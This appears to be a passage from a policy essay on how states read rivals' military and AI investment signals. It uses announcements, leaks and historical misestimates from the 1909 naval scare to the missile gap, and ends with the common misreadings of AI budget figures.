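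Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about what the rival can see. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the rival sees the decision to invest while it can still respond. In Baliga and Sjöström's, inspectors arrive after the programme has succeeded or failed. A published AI budget is more like seeing the decision to invest, and a demonstration of a finished weapon is more like an inspection, so the two models together give more support to publishing budgets than to opening arsenals to inspection. Neither model fits AI closely, because both assume that force can remove the threat, which is doubtful when a state can copy its software to another building.

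Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, explain why states might create uncertainty even if they begin with no secrets. In their models, two states invest in military capacity, then bargain, and go to war if the bargaining fails. Each gains by keeping the other uncertain about its exact strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

If a state always bought 1,000 drones, its rival would make concessions suited to that number. The state could then secretly buy none, receive the same concessions and save the money, but the rival would expect this and stop conceding. A predictable level of arms is therefore hard to sustain unless the rival can observe it. Meirowitz and Sartori use their result to explain why states spend so much on secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger. If they are right, better accounting would not remove the information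 asymmetry, because states would have reasons to recreate it.

### How much an announcement should change an estimate

Suppose that 30 of every 100 AI programmes are large and 70 are small. Governments announce all the large ones and half of the small ones, since they may benefit from making a small programme look large. They therefore announce 30 large programmes and 35 small ones. A planner who hears an announcement should raise her estimate that the programme is large from 30 per cent to about 46 per cent (30 ÷ 65).

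The general rule uses odds:

odds after the signal = odds before × (share of large programmes that send it ÷ share of small programmes that send it)

Before the announcement, the odds that the programme is large are 3 to 7. Large programmes are twice as likely as small ones to have an announcement, so the odds become 6 to 7. If governments hid half of their large programmes, announcements would be equally common for both sizes, and the planner could learn nothing about size from either an announcement or silence. In the original example, by contrast, silence proved that the programme was small.

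A costly action that outsiders can check is much more informative than an announcement alone. Suppose 90 per cent of large programmes build a test range for flying hundreds of drones at once, because they need it, but only 10 per cent of small ones do, because for them it would be an expensive way to impress rivals. Of the 30 large and 35 small programmes that are announced, 27 large ones and 3.5 small ones would then have a range. A planner who hears an announcement and sees the range on a satellite image should put the chance that the programme is large at about 89 per cent.

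The range is good evidence of a large programme because it would cost a small one much more relative to its needs. The planner must also be able to tell a real range from a fake. If half the small programmes could afford a fake that looked real from space, the chance that the programme was large would fall to about 61 per cent.

Real planners don't know any of these percentages. Planners in two countries could hear the same announcement and reach very different estimates because one group thinks the announcing government boasts more often.

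### Replicator

Hicks announced the Replicator drone programme on 28 August 2023. She promised to field "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, to offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and people. *Move Fast and Scale*, which she published with her former speechwriter, Sherman, in June 2026, gives the fullest account of why she did it in public, though hardly an impartial one. They write that intelligence specialists helped choose wording that would have the right effect on the PLA, but that they also wanted to excite industry and Congress, and to make the announcement before anyone in the Pentagon could weaken the plan.

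When the Pentagon announced the initiative, it had not yet chosen the drones, and Congress had not approved money specifically for it. Rivals could learn little from the announcement itself, because a government with a much smaller programme could have given the same speech. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a House committee that there was little evidence the Pentagon and industry could field thousands of useful systems in two years. The deadline made the promise somewhat more informative, because missing it would be embarrassing.

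The Pentagon then made it difficult to check whether it had met the deadline. It named some of the drones, including AeroVironment's Switchblade 600, which circles until it finds a target and then crashes into it. But it kept secret the long-range strike weapons and uncrewed vessels in the second group of purchases, according to Defense Daily's *DoD’s Replicator 1.2 Includes Small UASs, Loitering Munition, Drone Development Effort*. When the first deliveries began in 2024, Hicks did not say how many drones had arrived, what type they were or where they had been delivered, the South China Morning Post noted.

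The published funding figure would also have led outsiders to underestimate Replicator. Congress said that its fiscal 2024 defence bill contained "more than $200,000,000" for the programme. Hicks and Sherman reveal that the Pentagon and Congress had agreed to acknowledge only an approximate total, smaller than the real one, to keep the individual budget lines secret. Those lines would have shown which kinds of drones the Pentagon was buying first.

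In March 2024 Hicks said Replicator would cost about $1 billion over two years. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) lists a request to move $300 million from other fiscal 2023 programmes, $200 million in 2024 appropriations and a $500 million request for 2025. These add up to $1 billion, but the match with Hicks's figure may be a coincidence. Hicks and Sherman say that Congress cancelled the money the Pentagon had offered to move and put it into the 2024 bill, so the first two amounts may overlap.

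Later spending is even less clear. Hicks and Sherman estimate that the 2025 reconciliation law put between $4 billion and $8 billion into expanding Replicator's capabilities, and they don't expect the Pentagon or Congress to confirm a number. Both helped create the programme, so a foreign analyst is unlikely to produce a narrower estimate.

Chinese state television broadcast a programme about Replicator, featuring a hologram of Hicks, within days of the announcement, and a half-hour special a year later. Other Chinese commentary called the plan "wishful thinking" and "a fantasy". Hicks and Sherman reasonably take this coverage and commentary as evidence that Beijing was paying attention, but it is weaker evidence of what PLA planners privately believed, since a government chooses what its television channels broadcast.

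The sceptics were right that the Pentagon would not field thousands of drones by August 2025. The Congressional Research Service cites a former defence official who said it had fielded only hundreds of systems by that summer. Hicks and Sherman quote a former official who added that thousands more were on contract. A Chinese planner who prepared for the August deadline would have been too early, but one who dismissed the whole plan would have been unprepared for its successor, DAWG, which has the largest item in the fiscal 2027 request.

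The secrecy also drew complaints in Congress, where some members said they could not get information. The Congressional Research Service warned that the lack of information could raise doubts about whether the Pentagon had analysed the costs properly. Hicks and Sherman concede that giving the total and explaining the funding earlier might have prevented some of the criticism.

### Stargate

President Trump announced Stargate at the White House on 21 January 2025, beside the heads of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. The companies said they intended to invest $500 billion over four years in American data centres for OpenAI, and would start deploying $100 billion immediately. The planned investment was private, but a foreign planner who saw the president announce it could easily have mistaken it for a state programme. Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, promptly said that the partners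 did not have the money, which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied.

Some large commitments followed, but the figures covered different things. In May 2025 the developers of the first site, in Abilene, Texas, said they had secured $15 billion in debt and equity. In September the Stargate partners named five more sites and put planned investment at more than $400 billion over three years. Newspapers reported the same month that OpenAI had agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years.

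The $15 billion is the best signal of the three, although it is only 3 per cent of the original announcement. Lenders and investors had their own money at risk, so they had reason to check the project, and anyone with satellite images could watch the construction. The $300 billion was OpenAI's promise to pay Oracle, mostly from revenue it had not yet earned. That promise matters more than a press release because Oracle would have to build data centres to fulfil the contract, but OpenAI might renegotiate or fail to pay. The $400 billion was still a plan. The figures also overlap, since Oracle would supply some of the computing from Stargate sites, and none of them is the amount the partners had spent.

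The $500 billion figure helped the companies attract lenders and suppliers, and it let the president take credit for a big investment. The partners would therefore probably have chosen a high number whether they expected to spend all of it or much less. This makes the announcement better evidence that they wanted to build a great deal than that they would spend $500 billion.

### The Beijing parade

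China displayed many uncrewed systems in its military parade on 3 September 2025, including drones apparently designed to fly beside crewed fighters, two types of very large uncrewed submarine, uncrewed boats and four-legged robots. A Chinese general had said beforehand that all the equipment in the parade was made in China and in active service. Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un were among the guests, so the audience included friendly governments as well as rivals.

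The parade was more informative than a speech because outsiders could examine the equipment. They could estimate a submarine's length from photographs and use that to guess roughly how much it might carry. But an empty hull on a lorry looks much the same as a working submarine. Five years earlier, Holmes borrowed Luttwak's description of advanced weapons in peacetime as "black boxes" when writing about Chinese destroyers that resembled American ones. The description suits autonomous systems even better, because a drone that can choose its own route looks exactly like one that needs a pilot on the ground.

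The display was therefore quite good evidence that China had designed these vehicles, but weak evidence about the AI in them. An analyst could not derive a spending figure from it, because it gave no prices and a few examples of each type don't show whether the PLA has ten or a thousand. However, the parade fits the PLA's procurement notices, which included requests to control more than 80 aircraft at once. The PLA wrote those notices for suppliers and staged the parade partly for foreigners, so the similarity between them makes China's interest in uncrewed systems easier to believe.

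### What leaks have revealed

Foreign planners may learn more from leaks than from announcements because the government did not approve the leaks or choose their contents to impress rivals. Leaks can still mislead, and four American cases had quite different effects on outside estimates.

In August 2013 the Washington Post published part of the US intelligence budget from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor. The government already disclosed the total for the National Intelligence Program, but not how it was divided. The leaked request of $52.6 billion for fiscal 2013 included $14.7 billion for the CIA and $10.8 billion for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications. Outsiders had estimated the CIA's budget to be much lower and generally thought the NSA was the larger agency.

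This leak corrected outside estimates. The figures could mislead mainly because they were a budget request. Congress appropriated about the same total, but automatic spending cuts later reduced it to $49.0 billion, so anyone who treated the leaked total as spending would have overestimated it by about 7 per cent. The published tables had no category for AI, and no later leak has provided a comparable breakdown of AI spending.

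The 2018 disclosures about Project Maven were both helpful and misleading. The Pentagon had openly set up Maven in 2017 to use AI to analyse drone footage, but few people outside Google knew that the company was working on it until Gizmodo reported this in March 2018. Thousands of employees protested, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Managers had told staff that the contract was worth $9 million, but leaked emails showed that Google's sales team expected the business to grow from $15 million to as much as $250 million a year.

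The emails corrected the impression that Maven was a minor experiment for Google, but the $250 million was a sales forecast, and Google left before it could earn that much. The protests could also have led foreign readers to think that American technology companies would refuse military work, but Maven continued with other suppliers. By May 2025 the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract for Maven software to almost $1.3 billion.

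Leaks about Replicator mainly corrected estimates of its progress. In August 2025 Reuters reported that two drone boats from different manufacturers had collided during a Navy test off California the previous month, and that a drone boat had capsized a support vessel in another test. As the Pentagon's two-year timeline was ending, these reports gave outsiders evidence that buying drones was easier than making them work together. The Wall Street Journal then reported that delays were one reason for moving the programme to DAWG. These reports did not show how often the tests succeeded.

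An earlier leak about Replicator was less reliable. In December 2023 at least three executives who had attended an off-the-record meeting with Hicks complained anonymously to Politico, whose headline included the phrase "Disorganized and Confusing". Hicks and Sherman write that Hicks approved the first group of drones that same week, on schedule, and that several other chief executives called the article misleading. The complaints may have been sincere, but companies that hoped to sell drones to the Pentagon had their own interests in how it ran the programme.

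Much of the information about the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon in early 2026 came from the two sides' own statements, so it was not a leak in the usual sense. But the Pentagon had not planned to publicise how it used the company's Claude models. In 2025 it had announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The Pentagon later demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Anthropic later sued.

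The four equal contract ceilings had made the companies seem equally important to the Pentagon. During the dispute, outsiders learned that Claude was already running on classified networks for work such as intelligence analysis and operational planning, and that the government was allowing up to six months to replace it. They could then correct their estimates of how much the Pentagon depended on one supplier, but they learned almost nothing about how much it spent. Both sides also had reasons to slant their accounts, since Anthropic benefited from appearing useful and the Pentagon from appearing able to manage without it. A rival might have concluded that American military AI was in disarray, although OpenAI agreed to supply models for classified networks almost immediately.

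### Why leaks are believed, and how they mislead

An announcement of a successful test is weak evidence because governments like to announce successes. A leaked report of a failure is stronger evidence, since the government would have preferred to hide it. Secret information is often no more accurate than public information, though people tend to assume it is. A secret budget request is still only a request, and a leaked sales forecast can be as optimistic as a published one.

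Leaks can together give a false picture even if each one is true. Suppose a country runs 100 drone tests and 20 fail. Insiders leak half of the failures and a tenth of the successes, because failures make better stories and upset more people. The public then hears about 10 failures and 8 successes. A foreign analyst who counted the reports would conclude that 56 per cent of tests fail, nearly three times the true rate.

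A project that employs commercial engineers, competes for suppliers and answers to Congress is also more likely to leak than a small classified one, because more people might talk to a reporter. China's controls on its press and officials make similar disclosures rarer there, so Chinese planners can read about American drone boats colliding, while American planners see Chinese ones paraded on lorries. This may lead Chinese planners to underrate American programmes and American planners to overrate Chinese ones.

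Governments can exploit the trust that rivals place in secrets. In the 1980s the United States learned from French intelligence which Western technology Soviet spies were looking for. According to a former CIA official whom Green and Long cite, the Pentagon then fed the spies misleading information about stealth aircraft. The Soviets probably learned that stealth worked, but not enough to defeat it. By 1988 the CIA had found no evidence of a Soviet system that could defeat it. A planner who receives a leaked document about a rival's AI programme therefore has to consider that the rival may have leaked it deliberately.

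## Past arms races driven by wrong estimates

Historians can now use declassified files and official records to compare what governments believed about a rival's arms with what the rival had. In several well-known cases, officials had a good deal of accurate information but drew the wrong conclusions from it. More openness might have helped in some cases, but in others the rival had already published the important facts.

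### The naval scare of 1909

In early 1909 the British government feared that Germany was secretly building dreadnoughts, the newest type of battleship, ahead of its published timetable. Seligmann reconstructs the episode in *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, using files from the Admiralty, which ran the British navy. The timetable implied that Germany would have no more than 13 dreadnoughts and similar ships by spring 1912. The Admiralty thought 17 likely and 21 possible, but Germany had ten by that date.

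The reports behind the scare were largely true. In autumn 1908 the German navy promised contracts for two ships it was not due to order until April 1909. The British naval attaché in Berlin reported this, and Trevor Dawson, an executive at the arms company Vickers, went to look. When the Schichau shipyard in Danzig refused to let him in, he walked onto the ice in front of it and saw that work had begun on a battleship. Dawson also reported that the arms manufacturer Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, an ingredient of armour, for the second half of 1909. That was about as much as all the main British arms firms used in a year.

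The Admiralty wrongly assumed that ships begun early would be finished early. Slade, the director of naval intelligence, thought the Germans might need little more than two years to build a ship, but their yards took 36 to 40 months. British visitors had seen excellent shipyards and gun factories, but they seem to have known much less about the German navy's cumbersome procurement rules, or about its armour supplier, which had a near-monopoly and often delivered late.

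The Admiralty also misread the German budget. Germany had asked for much larger first payments on the new ships than on earlier ones, and the Admiralty took this as a sign of faster building. The published figure was correct, but it could reflect either faster building or more expensive ships. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, explained to Parliament two years later that the ships were more expensive (Hansard, 1911).

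Britain had planned to order four dreadnoughts in 1909–10, but the government took powers to order four more. An MP later reminded McKenna that the prime minister had said this was only because Germany might have 17 ships in 1912 rather than 13 (Hansard, 1911). On 29 March 1909, thirteen days after giving Parliament his forecast, McKenna said it now appeared certain that Germany would not have even 13 ready before the end of 1912. At about the same time Admiral Tirpitz, the head of the German navy office, admitted the early contracts. He said he had wanted a better price, and that the Danzig yard had started early to avoid dismissing its workers.

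The government confirmed the four extra ships that July anyway. By then McKenna was pointing to Italy and Austria, which had each announced four large ships (Hansard, *Shipbuilding Naval Policy*, 1909). He later put the price of the latest type of battleship at about £1.9 million (Hansard, 1911), so the four extra ships cost roughly £7.6 million. The navy's total budget request rose by £2.8 million in 1909–10 and by a further £5.5 million the next year (Hansard, 1910).

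### The missile gap

From 1957 to 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was, or soon would be, far ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory. The best account of the mistake is a declassified CIA history by Parkinson and Potter (1975), in *Closing the Missile Gap*. They date the start of the controversy to an estimate of December 1957, written after the Soviets had tested an ICBM and launched two Sputnik satellites. According to the estimate, the Soviet programme had an extremely high priority and might be a crash programme.

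Khrushchev encouraged this belief. In February 1959 he announced that the Soviet Union had "organized the mass production" of ICBMs, and in a June paper the CIA accepted his claim as fact. The table shows the forecasts in the main American estimate of February 1960 and the number of launchers that later analysis found.

| Date | Actual Soviet launchers | Forecast by the Air Force | Forecast by most agencies |
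|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140 to 200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250 to 350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350 to 450 |

The Air Force's estimate of Soviet ICBMs for mid-1961 was within the range that the other agencies gave, which was 35 to 50 times the true number. The Air Force often gets the blame for the missile gap, and its forecasts for later years were the highest.

The analysts had seen the Soviets keep testing their first ICBM, the SS-6, and concluded that they would deploy it widely. They based the low forecast on the output of one factory and the high forecast on the output of two. But the Soviets had decided to deploy very few SS-6s. The missile was enormous, its supercooled fuel could not stay in it for long, and the Soviets were developing a smaller missile that was easier to use.

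CIA analysts learned from American contractors what it took to deploy missiles in the United States, and worked out that a Soviet force of 500 missiles would need hundreds of thousands of construction workers and many factories. They could find no sign of such an effort. In spring 1960 a working group evaluated about 95 possible launch locations and could confirm only one, the Soviet test range. The Air Force's explanation was that American intelligence was missing the evidence.

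The United States corrected the error with sources that Khrushchev did not control. In August 1960, three months after the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane, a Corona satellite returned the first usable satellite photographs of the Soviet Union. Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the CIA and the British, reported in May 1961 that Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a tremendous ICBM programme when there was practically nothing. Satellites then photographed new launch sites under construction. In September, the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) put Soviet strength at 10 to 25 launchers. It also forecast 75 to 125 for mid-1963, which was about right.

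The Air Force still dissented and thought there had been about 50 launchers that summer. A 1963 estimate in the State Department's historical series confirmed that the Soviets had stopped at four SS-6 launchers.

Some of Khrushchev's missile threat was real. According to the September estimate, the Soviets had 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within range of NATO targets in Europe. But his bluff about ICBMs backfired, because most of the American government believed it for a time and the United States built more missiles.

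President Kennedy expanded the American programme in March 1961, six months before the September estimate. His additions included ten Polaris submarines and 150 Minuteman missiles, according to Time's *Defense*. A budget table published by the State Department shows proposals to add $2.0 billion to a defence request of $41.8 billion for fiscal 1962, an increase of almost 5 per cent, though not all of it was for missiles.

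The administration kept its missile programme after the gap had disappeared. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, treated the programme as a hedge against the missiles that Soviet factories might still produce. Six years later, in the speech *Mutual Deterrence*, McNamara (1967) said that the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal if it had had more accurate information about Soviet plans. He was arguing for restraint at the time, but the admission is notable because he had approved the weapons himself. It suggests that an honest Soviet count of launchers in 1961 would not have been enough, because McNamara wanted to know what the Soviets were going to build, and they may not have decided.

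### The CIA's revision of Soviet defence spending

In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of Soviet defence spending in roubles. It raised its estimate of defence's share of the Soviet economy from about 6–8 per cent to 11–13 per cent. For 1967, the CIA's *Mr. R. Helms' briefing notes on Soviet defense spending and economic policy* (1967) gave 20.4 billion roubles for military and space spending. After the revision, the CIA's *Intelligence Assessment Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* gave 35 to 40 billion for defence in the same year. The two figures may use different prices, but that is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

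The CIA said that it had mainly been wrong about prices. It estimated Soviet military spending by counting forces and working out what they cost. Suppose it had counted 1,000 tanks and priced them at 100,000 roubles each. If it then learned that each tank cost 200,000 roubles, its estimate of spending would double, but the Soviet army would still have 1,000 tanks. The higher figure would even be mildly reassuring, because it would mean that the same force was a greater burden on the Soviet economy.

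Critics doubted that prices explained the whole revision. In 1974 William Colby, then the CIA's director, had told Congress that weapons and construction fell from about 40 per cent of Soviet defence spending in 1960 to about 20 per cent in 1972. The revised estimates put their share at about 40 per cent from 1970 onwards. Since the estimate of total spending had also doubled, the estimate for weapons and construction was now about four times as high. *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* argued that the agency seemed to have greatly raised its view of how many weapons the Soviets had, or how good they were. Prices alone could explain the change only if the weapons and construction had cost about four times what the CIA had assumed.

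Revisions like this make it easy to misjudge growth. Someone who compared the old figure for 1967 with the new figure of 53 to 58 billion roubles for 1977 would conclude that Soviet defence spending had risen to more than two and a half times its 1967 level. The revised figures for both years show a rise of about 50%.

The CIA was slower to see that the growth was ending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows*, the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency agreed in the 1980s that a slowdown had begun in 1974, two years earlier than they had believed. Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, suggested that purchases had stopped growing because Soviet leaders may have thought they were already buying enough. The American build-up of the late 1970s and 1980s therefore began after Soviet purchases had levelled off.

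Some American comparisons made Soviet military spending look larger than American spending. One CIA estimate put the cost of Soviet military programmes in 1983 at $235 billion, against $204 billion for the United States, but it valued the Soviet programmes at American prices, as the Long Term Strategy Group later did with Chinese equipment. The true burden of military spending on the Soviet economy remains uncertain, partly because Soviet officials set prices that often had little to do with costs.

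### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The closest precedent for a race in AI budgets began in 1982, when the Japanese government launched a ten-year project to build "fifth generation" computers that could reason. Many Americans feared that Japan would overtake their computer industry. The next year DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started the Strategic Computing Initiative to produce machine intelligence. *Strategic Computing* (Roland 2002) puts DARPA's additional spending on computer research at about $1 billion over the following decade.

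Japan spent about $400 million on the Fifth Generation project, according to a 1992 press report reproduced by San José State University. DARPA's programme alone therefore cost about two and a half times as much as the project that had caused the alarm. Other responses listed in *Project START* include Europe's ESPRIT programme, Britain's Alvey programme and MCC, a research consortium of American companies.

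The Japanese project ended without reaching many of its goals, and Japan's own computer companies did not want the technology it produced. The government offered to give away the software, even to foreigners.

Japan had not hidden very much. It had announced the project's aims, and American officials could find budget figures for related work. For example, a January 1983 briefing in the files of the CIA (1983) listed $200 million for a separate Japanese project to build a very fast computer. The Americans misjudged what the money would achieve. Miller (2012), an American report written in the 1980s and put online much later, cited Japan's record in other industries as cause for worry. Japan's record in software would have been more reassuring. *Toward the Future*, an MIT working paper, notes that the country's cooperative research projects in that field had produced limited results since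 the late 1960s.

A more detailed budget would not have corrected this error, because a research project can spend exactly what its managers planned and still fail. People could learn only by waiting that the Fifth Generation machines would not take over the industry, and by then most of the American money had been spent.

### German rearmament and the South African bomb

Underestimates can do more harm than overestimates. The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having an air force, but Germany built one in secret and revealed it in 1935. British intelligence agencies "first badly underestimated German rearmament, then wildly overestimated it", according to the publisher's description of Wark's *The Ultimate Enemy*. The underestimate gave Britain less reason to build aircraft and train pilots while it still had plenty of time, and the later overestimate made war look more dangerous when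 Britain was deciding whether to make concessions to Hitler.

Poor intelligence was probably not the main reason Britain rearmed late. The government and the press knew a good deal about German rearmament, but many voters and ministers did not want to pay for a response. Still, the case shows the danger of always discounting alarming reports, because a British official who had learned from 1909 to distrust them would have been badly wrong in 1934.

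South Africa's nuclear programme is sometimes considered a possible example of the opposite lesson, that secrecy can prevent a race. The CIA's *South Africa* (1993) reported that President F. W. de Klerk revealed in March 1993 that the country had assembled six of seven planned nuclear weapons between 1974 and 1989. He had already had them destroyed. The programme cost about $250 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A First in the Age of the Atom*. That averages less than $17 million a year, so even a careful reader of South Africa's budget might have missed it.

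None of South Africa's neighbours built a bomb in response, but secrecy was probably not the reason. Most analysts already assumed in the 1980s that the programme existed (Kelley, 2020), and the neighbours were much poorer and had no comparable nuclear industry. The case does show that a state can hide the details of a small programme for years.

### How the estimates went wrong

British officials in 1909 and American officials during the missile gap treated an estimate of what a rival could build as a forecast of what it would build. Gerald Spicer, a British Foreign Office clerk, defended this in 1909, writing that what mattered to Britain about the Germans was "what they can do when the need arises", not what they said they were doing. Admiral Fisher, the head of the British navy, wanted "a large margin against lying" because Tirpitz, the German navy secretary, had previously denied ordering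 ships early.

Planning for the worst was reasonable for Britain, which depended on imported food and could have lost a war by losing control of the sea. Building four unnecessary battleships was a much smaller loss. But planners can easily come to treat the worst case as the expected one. The Admiralty began with evidence that Germany had started two ships a few months early, and ended up predicting a German fleet of 17 or 21.

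In 1960, American officials tried to avoid overestimating the Soviet missile threat and suffered for it politically. The defence secretary, Thomas Gates, said there was no missile gap, because intelligence agencies now based their estimates on what the Soviets intended to do instead of what they could do. Senator Lyndon Johnson promptly called a hearing to find out why the "yardstick" had changed, and senators questioned the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, for much of a day. An agency that lowers its estimate of a threat may have to defend the change more vigorously than one that raises it.

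Officials also assumed that a rival would behave as they would. McKenna told Parliament in 1911 that Britain was building its big ships in two years each, close to the speed that Slade had expected of Germany, so the Admiralty may partly have based its estimate of German shipbuilding on its own shipyards. In 1961 the Air Force argued that the Soviets would prefer to deploy the clumsy SS-6 in quantity while they waited for a better missile, because otherwise their force would grow unacceptably slowly, but the Soviets accepted the delay.

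Comparisons with one's own country can still be useful, however. American experience of building launch sites led CIA analysts to doubt that the Soviets had hundreds. The comparison worked because any country needs workers, roads and concrete to install big missiles. Analysts went wrong when they used American experience to guess what Soviet leaders would choose.

Some agencies gained from high estimates. The Air Force operated American bombers and land-based missiles, and a large Soviet missile force was a strong argument for buying more of both. Parkinson and Potter write that the 36 dissenting footnotes to the estimate of August 1960 supported the short-term interests of the individual services. The Army and Navy gave the lowest forecast, 200 ICBMs by mid-1963, which was the closest to the truth. But they competed with the Air Force for money, so they also had a reason to prefer a low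 estimate.

The British were more careful about this in some ways. When H. H. Mulliner, who managed an arms factory, told them in 1906 that Krupp was expanding, the Controller of the Navy asked for confirmation from "an unprejudiced source". But the Admiralty readily trusted Dawson, whose company also stood to gain from battleship orders. Seligmann thinks this was because Dawson had been a naval officer. His reports happened to be accurate, but the Admiralty trusted them because of who he was, without weighing his interests.

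Corrections usually came after governments had committed the money. The United States took almost four years to correct its estimate of the missile gap, and American agencies did not recognise the Soviet slowdown of 1974 until the following decade. The British corrected their forecast within two weeks, but this made little difference because they did not believe Tirpitz's promises. Governments also found it hard to cancel weapons programmes that already had budgets and supporters in the legislature.

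### Would governments have spent the money anyway?

The main objection to blaming bad estimates is that domestic politics would have led to the same spending without them. Officials may exaggerate a threat, or believe in one too readily, because they already want the money. If so, better information about the rival would have reduced spending very little.

Seligmann quotes the historian Nicholas Lambert's view that in 1909 the Admiralty was less worried about Germany than it seemed and used public fear to get a bigger budget. Defence-in-Depth's *Was the Anglo-German Naval Race a Mirage* (2016) disputes a related claim, that German expansion did not drive British naval policy at all. Seligmann has good evidence that the Admiralty's fear was sincere. McKenna was a former Treasury minister whom the prime minister had appointed to resist naval spending, and he risked his career by demanding more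 ships. The navy's internal documents still described the early German contracts as fact in 1913, when the navy had nothing to gain from repeating the story.

But sincere officials can still have other reasons to spend. The previous government had planned four large armoured ships a year, but McKenna's government had laid down only eight in three years, while Germany laid down eleven. The four extra ships of 1909 brought Britain's total back to exactly what the earlier plan would have produced. Britain would probably have had to make up some of that shortfall eventually, because the German fleet was growing even without a secret acceleration. Without the false estimate, Britain would probably still have built the ships, but a year or two later and with much more difficulty in getting them through a divided cabinet.

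The objection is stronger for the missile gap. Kennedy had made the gap an issue in his election campaign, the Air Force and many members of Congress wanted more missiles, and the administration kept its programme after learning that the gap did not exist. If the estimate had been the only reason for the programme, Kennedy could have cut it in late 1961. But he might have found it harder to campaign for a build-up if the public had known in 1960 that the Soviets had almost no ICBMs. The wrong estimate probably mattered a great deal in starting the build-up and much less in keeping it going.

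Domestic and international politics explain the rise in US military spending better than the CIA's revision of its Soviet estimates does. Supporters of higher spending could cite the CIA's striking new figure, but Americans were also reacting to visible Soviet weapons, the invasion of Afghanistan and the hostage crisis in Iran. Nobody can identify any sum that the United States spent because the CIA had changed the rouble prices it used.

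The American response to Japan had mixed motives. Roland presents Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, as the visionary behind Strategic Computing and Robert Cooper, the agency's director, as its salesman. Kahn wanted the research for his own reasons, and the Japanese project was a convenient argument for funding it. Miller wrote that the Japanese "may have done a great service" by drawing attention to the need for faster progress in computing. DARPA would very likely have funded some of this work without a Japanese rival, but perhaps with less money and more slowly.

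## How AI investment figures are misread, and what follows

Many of the most misleading AI investment figures since 2017 came from public documents that described them accurately. Readers then repeated the figures without the descriptions, treating targets as budgets, contract ceilings as spending, multi-year totals as annual ones, private money as state money, and partial costs as full costs.

### A target reported as a budget

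China's State Council released its New Generation AI Development Plan on 20 July 2017. According to DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), the plan's best-known figure, 1 trillion yuan by 2030, is a target for the size of the core AI industry, not for spending. English-language readers could have known this within a day, because Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) correctly described the 1 trillion yuan as annual revenue. The date in its headline was imprecise, since the plan aimed for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

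Reports soon described the 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion, as money that China had promised to spend. Brookings' panel summary *How the U.S. and China can compete and cooperate on artificial intelligence* said that China "has committed to investing $150 billion" to become a global leader in AI. RANE's *AI and the Return of Great Power Competition* (2018), from a company that sells geopolitical analysis, went further and put Chinese spending at "hundreds of billions of dollars".

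Spread over the 13 years to 2030, $150 billion would be about $11.5 billion a year. The best estimate from that period is lower. *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* (Acharya and Arnold, 2019) put China's public spending on AI research, civilian and military, at $2.0 billion to $8.4 billion in 2018. Acharya and Arnold had little confidence in the exact range, but were fairly sure the government was not spending tens of billions a year. It is a coincidence that the two annual figures are not very far apart, because an industry can reach 1 trillion yuan in sales with little public money if customers like its products, or miss the target despite huge subsidies.

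The targets are also hard to use as a measure of the industry, because officials define it differently. China's industry minister put the core AI industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025 (INP-WealthPK, 2026), which is three times the plan's 2025 target of 400 billion and already above its 2030 target. But a research institute affiliated with the same ministry put the sector's revenue at 2.0 trillion yuan in 2023 and forecasts 12.6 trillion for 2030 (Ma, 2026, *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*).

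The newest target is likely to be misread in similar ways. China's chief economic planner expects AI-related industries to be worth more than 10 trillion yuan ($1.45 trillion) by 2030, according to China Daily's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026). The Pentagon's total budget request for fiscal 2027 happens to be the same amount.

### Ceilings and sums for several years

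Even writers sceptical of AI companies sometimes report a contract's maximum value as if it had been paid. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that Scale AI, which prepares data for AI models, "received a $249m DoD deal in 2022". The deal was a blanket purchase agreement, and $249 million was the limit on orders under it. In the Brookings count of federal AI contracts, the government had committed about 8 per cent of the contracts' potential value. At that rate, the agreement would lead to about $20 million in orders, though the true figure could be quite different.

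Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, gave Congress two figures that are easy to misuse because they cover different periods. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years and that Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chan states both periods, but a reader who forgot them would think Microsoft was spending one and a half times as much as Alibaba. Alibaba's plan averages about $17.7 billion a year, so Microsoft's annual spending was about four and a half times as much. That average is also out of date, because Alibaba's capital spending of all kinds reached about $10 billion in the June quarter of 2026.

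Figures for state-backed funds can be misread in several of these ways at once. Acharya and Arnold identified 48 Chinese funds that might invest in AI and, by reducing the funds' announced targets, estimated a rough upper limit on what the funds invested in 2018.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Announced targets of the 48 funds | $628 billion |
| Money raised, if the funds had raised a third of their targets | $209 billion |
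| Money invested in 2018, at a fast rate of a fifth a year | About $40 billion |
| Money invested in AI companies in 2018 | $2 billion to $8 billion |

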